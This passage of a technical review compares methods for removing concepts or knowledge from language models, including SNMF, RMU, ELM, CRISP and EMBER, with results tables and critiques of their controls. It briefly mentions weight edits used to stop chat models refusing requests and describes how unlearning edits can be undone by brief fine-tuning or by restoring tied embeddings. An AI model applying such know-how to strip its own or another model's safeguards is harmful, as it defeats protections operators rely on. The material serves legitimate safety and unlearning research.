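Sparse autoencoder features offer another way to suppress a concept during generation. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, used them to make models' writing less like a story. They rated texts for narrativity, the average of three scores for how strongly a text presents characters who act and feel, a clear sequence of events, and a vivid world. They then selected the features whose activation had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with this rating. This gave 2,529 features in Google's Gemma 2 2B and 1,211 in Llama 3.1 8B, less than 1% of the total in each model.

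Switching off these features raised the prediction loss more for narrative texts than for others, in a test on 394 texts that people had rated for narrativity. The rise in loss correlated with the narrativity rating at 0.86 in Gemma and 0.84 in Llama, compared with 0.07 and 0.04 when random sets of the same number of features were switched off.

Liu and colleagues then asked the models for stories and explanations on 90 topics, in pairs such as "Write a story about a teacher" and "Write an explanation about a teacher". Switching off the selected features made the responses substantially less narrative, and did so more than switching off random features. With the selected features off, the models also did worse on tests of completing stories and answering questions about them, without a comparable drop on a test of elementary science.

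These results fit the view that the features help the models tell stories, but switching them off may also remove other information. The researchers chose features that are more active on narrative texts, so switching them off changes the hidden states for those texts more. The loss might then rise more for stories even if the features carried other information that is useful for predicting stories. Like random directions, random features are a weak control, because many of them may be inactive on these texts, and switching off an inactive feature changes nothing. A stricter control would use features that are equally active on stories but whose activation does not depend on how narrative a text is.

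The method used to generate text may also have hidden some damage. Both models were base models, which are prone to repetition, so Liu and colleagues used contrastive search, which favours likely tokens but penalises those too similar to what the model has already written. This makes it easier to judge how narrative a response is, but it also suppresses the repetition that Macocco and colleagues found after steering. A model whose text reads well under contrastive search might still get stuck repeating itself under ordinary sampling.

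## Removing a concept from the weights

The edits to running models described so far change the hidden states but not the weights. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad et al., 2025) argues that the unwanted knowledge therefore stays in the model, and anyone with a copy can run it without the edit. Two remedies are to write the edit into the weights or to train the model until it no longer shows the knowledge.

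### Folding a projection into a weight matrix

Suppose that a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W and adds constants c, and that an edit Rx + b comes just before it. Then

W(Rx + b) + c = (WR)x + (Wb + c).

Replacing a layer's weights W with WR and its constants c with Wb + c gives the same output as editing the state before the layer. In the two-feature example, a layer that computes x₁ + 4x₂ has the weights (1, 4). Multiplying them by the orthogonal projection gives (−1.5, 1.5). The new weights give −1.5 for the unedited state (2, 1), as the original weights do for the projected state.

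Concept scrubbing edits hidden states just after normalisation, right before the model multiplies them by weights. One could therefore fold all of its projections into LLaMA 7B's weights, adding bias terms where the model has none. The loss and what a nonlinear probe could recover would be the same as when the projections are applied while the model runs.

Only fixed linear edits fold in this way, which rules out MANCE, Oracle LEACE and autoregressive INLP.

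An edit can also go into the weights that write to the hidden state. The hidden state is a running sum, so if none of its terms has a component along a direction f, neither does the sum. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues used this fact to stop chat models from refusing requests. If f has length 1 and W produces one of the terms, the edit is

W − f(fᵀW).

*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* extends this edit to many directions with a method called SNMF. It finds directions by factorising the activity of the feed-forward blocks, then removes them from the weights that read from and write to the hidden state. In Gemma 2 2B, it changes fewer than 3% of the neurons in these blocks, so the rest of the model can still write along the same directions. The researchers also tried strengths of 4, 7 and 10, which reverse the component instead of deleting it, like the strong edits that suppressed horses.

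### Training a model to lose knowledge

A projection folded into the weights makes the same change to every input, and a formula gives its effect on the deleted direction. Training can make a change that depends on context, such as suppressing a feature in one kind of text but not in another. But only the training data and the loss limit what else training changes.

Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced RMU in 2024. It trains a few early layers to move the hidden states on target texts towards a fixed vector in a random direction. A second loss term keeps the hidden states on other texts close to their original values. When the target topic comes up, the later layers receive vectors unlike any in their training, which may explain why some of the resulting text is nonsense.

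ELM, which Rohit Gandikota and colleagues introduced the same year, works from the model's outputs. It uses the model itself to classify whether a continuation reflects the target concept or a harmless alternative, and shifts the next-token probabilities towards the alternative. ELM then trains LoRA matrices in the early layers to produce the shifted probabilities. Another loss term encourages fluent text about the target concept.

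RMU and ELM can change the whole hidden state. CRISP uses sparse autoencoder features to aim at part of it. For each feature, it counts the tokens that activate the feature in target texts and in harmless texts from the same field, and takes the features with the largest difference. It keeps those whose total activation is at least three times as high on the target texts. LoRA training then minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

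- the activation of the chosen features on target texts
- the squared change in hidden states on harmless texts
- the squared change in the last layer's hidden states on 20 harmless sentences about the field.

The first term also includes a multiple of the average activation of all features on the target texts, so the training affects more than the chosen features. The finished model runs without the autoencoder.

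### CRISP compared with RMU and ELM

Ashuach and colleagues compared the three methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They measured suppression with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where random guessing would get 25% right. They measured retained knowledge with ordinary biology questions and a general test, MMLU. To measure fluency, they had the models continue 100 sentence openings from the field, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored the continuations from 0 to 2. The table gives the mean fluency and standard deviation.

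| Model | Method | Target questions | Ordinary biology | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 ± 0.64 |
| | ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 55.3% | 0.25 ± 0.30 |
| | RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 ± 0.51 |
| | CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 ± 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% | 1.07 ± 0.68 |
| | ELM | 27.8% | 40.5% | 35.8% | 0.14 ± 0.19 |
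| | RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 0.76 ± 0.57 |
| | CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% | 0.92 ± 0.42 |

CRISP brought the target scores close to chance and preserved ordinary biology knowledge best. All three methods made the text less fluent. CRISP lowered Llama's fluency score by 0.47 points, more than a third of the original score. It still scored higher than RMU on fluency, by 0.21 points in Llama and 0.16 in Gemma. With 100 texts per method, those differences are between two and three standard errors, so they are probably real but not large.

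The standard deviations call for some caution. The paper gives ELM a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.30, but if every score is 0, 1 or 2, that mean requires a standard deviation of at least 0.43. Either the judge gave some scores in between or the 0.30 figure measures something else.

The published samples show two ways of losing fluency. Gemma with RMU repeated one sentence about tobacco smoke, asbestos and radiation after a prompt about carcinogens. Llama with ELM responded to a harmless prompt about viruses with "blah blah blah. I'm not going to talk about that."

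CRISP's advantage was smaller on cybersecurity. Gemma answered only 33.9% of those questions correctly before any edit, so there was little to remove. CRISP lowered this to 27.3%, and its fluency of 0.81 ± 0.56 was indistinguishable from ELM's 0.76 ± 0.63. Ashuach and colleagues combine suppression, retained knowledge, general knowledge, fluency and presence of the topic into an overall score. The unedited Gemma scored 52.6 and CRISP scored 49.0. RMU and ELM scored below the unedited model on both topics and both models, partly because suppression is only one of the five measures. The ranking can also change with the target. When the researchers removed knowledge of Harry Potter from Llama, CRISP suppressed more, but RMU had the better overall score and a fluency of 0.82, compared with 0.64 for CRISP.

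Ashuach and colleagues want the edited model to keep writing about biology, so they count a high score for the topic's presence as a success. In the experiments on horses, a high score meant that the edit had failed. An unlearning method aims to remove a body of facts, while a projection aims to remove a labelled property of the text, and a model can lose either one without losing the other.

### EMBER and the token embeddings

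RMU, ELM and CRISP train the model's layers. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* argues that part of the knowledge lies in the token embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up before the first layer. EMBER edits these vectors in three steps:

1. Factorise the embeddings of words from texts about the concept and from neutral texts, so that each embedding is roughly a sum of shared features. Each feature may belong to only 1% of the tokens.
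2. Select the features that are at least twice as strong, on average, in tokens found only in the concept's texts. A language model then checks that the tokens sharing a feature fit the concept.
3. Subtract δ times the contribution of the selected features from each affected embedding.

With δ = 1, this removes the estimated contribution once. The researchers tried values up to 200, and suppression improved quickly until about 50, so the effective edits subtracted the estimated contribution many times over. The direction of the edit still mattered. In Llama 3.1 8B, EMBER alone lowered accuracy on questions about the concept from 84.4% to 45.8%, while random noise scaled to the size of EMBER's edit on each token lowered it only to 76.9%.

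EMBER changed the embeddings of at most 174 tokens for any concept, but it can be hard to keep the edit from affecting other topics. After the researchers used SNMF and EMBER together to remove Valentine's Day from Llama, the model described the scent of a rose normally but got stuck in a loop when asked for a romantic film. Incoherent answers were most common for words that rarely appear outside texts about the concept. Methods that do not edit embeddings showed the same pattern, so EMBER cannot be the only cause.

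### Relearning after brief fine-tuning

A model can fail questions about a concept while most of the knowledge remains in its weights. To test for this, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* fine-tunes each edited model for two passes over paragraphs about the concept that leave out direct answers to the test questions. If accuracy on those questions then rises sharply, the model must have kept much of what it needed to answer them.

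The table gives averages over 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, baseball and the Second World War. The questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. Coherence is the average score, from 0 to 2, that a judging model gives for fluency and following instructions on general requests.

| Model | Method | Concept questions | After relearning | Similar topics | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
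| Gemma 2 2B | None | 73.3% | – | 89.2% | 1.95 |
| | RMU | 43.4% | 56% | 72.4% | 1.95 |
| | RMU + EMBER | 29.9% | 47% | 80.8% | 1.95 |
| | CRISP | 32.9% | 55% | 70.9% | 1.96 |
| | CRISP + EMBER | 29.2% | 42% | 82.0% | 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 84.4% | – | 92.4% | 1.96 |
| | RMU | 22.8% | 70% | 78.0% | 1.95 |
| | RMU + EMBER | 22.2% | 47% | 81.6% | 1.90 |
| | CRISP | 36.9% | 76% | 76.6% | 1.92 |
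| | CRISP + EMBER | 26.9% | 52% | 79.2% | 1.91 |
| | SNMF + EMBER | 29.1% | 35% | 76.4% | 1.92 |

RMU lowered Llama's accuracy below guessing, so the concepts seemed to be completely removed. Two passes of fine-tuning brought accuracy back to 70%, restoring about three quarters of the original lead over guessing. Adding EMBER substantially reduced the recovery, and SNMF with EMBER regained only six points.

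SNMF is the method in these experiments closest to a folded projection, and it resisted relearning quite well even without EMBER. In repeated runs on five concepts, relearning raised Llama's accuracy from 45.0% to 54.2% after SNMF, and from 32.6% to 74.2% after CRISP. One possible reason is that SNMF edits feed-forward weights across many layers, while RMU and CRISP make changes in a few early layers that further training can easily undo. SNMF had also suppressed the concepts less before relearning.

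The relearning results do not prove that EMBER removes facts. A model that no longer recognises the word "Hogwarts" will fail questions about it even if later layers still store the answers, and brief fine-tuning may not repair the embedding. According to the paper, an attacker could undo the edit in models such as Gemma, which use the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them. EMBER edits only the copy used for reading, so it could be restored from the other copy. The researchers left that second copy unedited because even small changes to it badly damaged the generated text.

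The coherence scores barely changed, but they were measured on general requests, which seldom involve the edited concept. Open-ended questions on similar topics showed much more damage. Gemma answered 81.9% of them correctly before any edit and only 41.9% after CRISP, although it still scored 70.9% on multiple-choice questions about similar topics. Adding EMBER to CRISP raised the open-ended score to 69.1%. It also raised the score on open-ended questions about the removed concept, from 2.1% to 10.1%. CRISP's very low score on the removed concept may therefore partly reflect a general loss of ability to answer.

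### Suppression before collapse

Trained methods also require deciding when to stop training. In *Between Suppression and Collapse*, Makovska and Fletcher (2026) tried to stop four models with 12 to 14 billion parameters from endorsing two political narratives: that NATO's expansion forced Russia to invade Ukraine, and that the United States exploits Taiwan and will abandon it. They saved each model every 10 training steps, up to step 260, to track how it changed.

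The training examples were the models' own answers that endorsed a narrative. All four training methods made those answers less likely, and three were also designed to preserve the model's behaviour on other texts. The models often still endorsed the narrative early in training, and late in training they often stopped only because their answers had become repetitive, broken or empty. The useful versions came in between, when endorsement had fallen and the text was still usable.

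To find them, Makovska and Fletcher used the score

s × (1 − g)²,

where s is the fall in endorsing answers as a share of the original number, and g is the share of degraded answers. If 40 of 50 original answers endorsed the narrative, 10 still do and 5 are degraded, then s = 0.75, g = 0.1 and the score is 0.61. The penalty matters because a broken answer no longer endorses anything and so raises s.

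The evaluation protocol, LENS, also includes reworded requests. The training answers came from direct requests to explain the narrative, while some test prompts attributed it to commentators or compared it with a rival explanation. At the selected steps, endorsement of the NATO narrative fell by 74% on direct requests and 70% on comparisons, with 14% and 8% of answers degraded, respectively. Endorsement of the Taiwan narrative fell by 77% and 58%, with at most 4% of answers degraded. These percentages are approximate because an automatic classifier labelled the answers, and in a calibration test about a quarter of those it marked as endorsements did not fully meet the human definition.

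Text that passes as usable can still be awkward. One edited Gemma model, asked why NATO's expansion forced Russia into conflict, replied, "Russia said they were, but Ukraine wasn't joining, nor planned to." A model could also get a high score even though its predictions had changed drastically. On the Taiwan narrative in English, TAIDE-Gemma scored a perfect 1.00 and lost only 1.3 points on MMLU, but its perplexity on reference answers about other subjects rose more than a hundredfold. Qwen scored 0.87 on the NATO narrative and its perplexity rose by about 7%, but a check for broken text would not have distinguished the two outcomes.

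### Text that returns under another decoding method

A model's output also depends on the method used to choose tokens from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. If an edit lowers one token's probability from 60% to 30% and another token rises to 35%, greedy decoding always chooses the second token, but sampling still chooses the first 30% of the time.

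Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, tested a method of editing weights on 634 passages that OLMo 7B could reproduce from its training data when given the preceding text. Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds a multiple of a fixed vector, called its output vector, to the hidden state. The method changes a few of these output vectors so that they contribute less to the score of a token in the memorised passage. It uses least squares to change their direct contributions to other tokens' scores as little as possible.

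With up to five vector changes per passage, greedy decoding still reproduced 14.5% of the passages. A stricter test that added sampling and beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once, raised the share to 24.5%. REVS, an older method, looked better under greedy decoding, with 12.6%, but did worse under the stricter test, with 32.0%. On the three other models the researchers tested, however, REVS left fewer passages recoverable.

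Making up to twenty changes per passage reduced recovery to 2.1%, but Hakimi and colleagues found that it also disrupted 53% of the unedited model's correct predictions of the same tokens in other contexts. Five changes disrupted 19%, and REVS disrupted 4%.

Damage also built up as edits for more passages accumulated in the same model. With five changes per passage, perplexity on Wikipedia text started at 16.6 and rose by an average of 1.3 after 50 passages and by 52.9 after 100. The increase after 100 passages ranged from 1.5 to 107.7, depending on the order of the edits. For REVS, the average increase after 100 passages was 2.1.

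### Projection at run time compared with changes to the weights

An operator can switch off a run-time projection or apply it only to some requests. If the model's weights are public, anyone running the model can switch it off too, so it offers poor protection. Folding the projection into the weights makes it as persistent as any other weight change. Since R deletes a direction, nobody can calculate W from WR alone, although anyone with an older copy of the model can restore W. If the edit is in the weights that read the hidden state, the concept may still be present in the hidden state, and further training could make the next layer use it again. LoRA changes are easy to reverse while their matrices are kept in a separate file, but not after someone has merged them into the weights and discarded the originals.

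Run-time computation is a weak reason to prefer either approach. In a model with 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, deleting one direction takes about 8,000 multiplications per token, while applying a single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix takes almost 17 million. Folding eliminates the extra computation and the need for software that can edit hidden states. Unlearning also adds no computation at run time once LoRA matrices are merged, but it takes longer to prepare. On one graphics processor, an RMU edit took 11 to 21 seconds and a CRISP edit about a minute. Choosing the settings took about an hour for RMU and more than two hours for CRISP.

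The nearest comparison for fluency comes from Hakimi and colleagues, who also tried to suppress the memorised passages by steering hidden states at run time. About as many passages remained recoverable with steering as with five vector changes, but steering produced more repetitive text. They did not test a projection, and memorised passages are a narrower target than a concept.

Neither *CRISP* nor *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* compares its methods with INLP, LEACE or another projection fitted to concept labels. Their fluency scores also come from different prompts and judges than the scores for steering and projection, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. A fair test would apply a LEACE edit to the weights of the same Llama model that CRISP edits, and fit both methods to the same target and harmless texts. It would then compare the generated text and retained knowledge at equal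 levels of suppression, before and after relearning.
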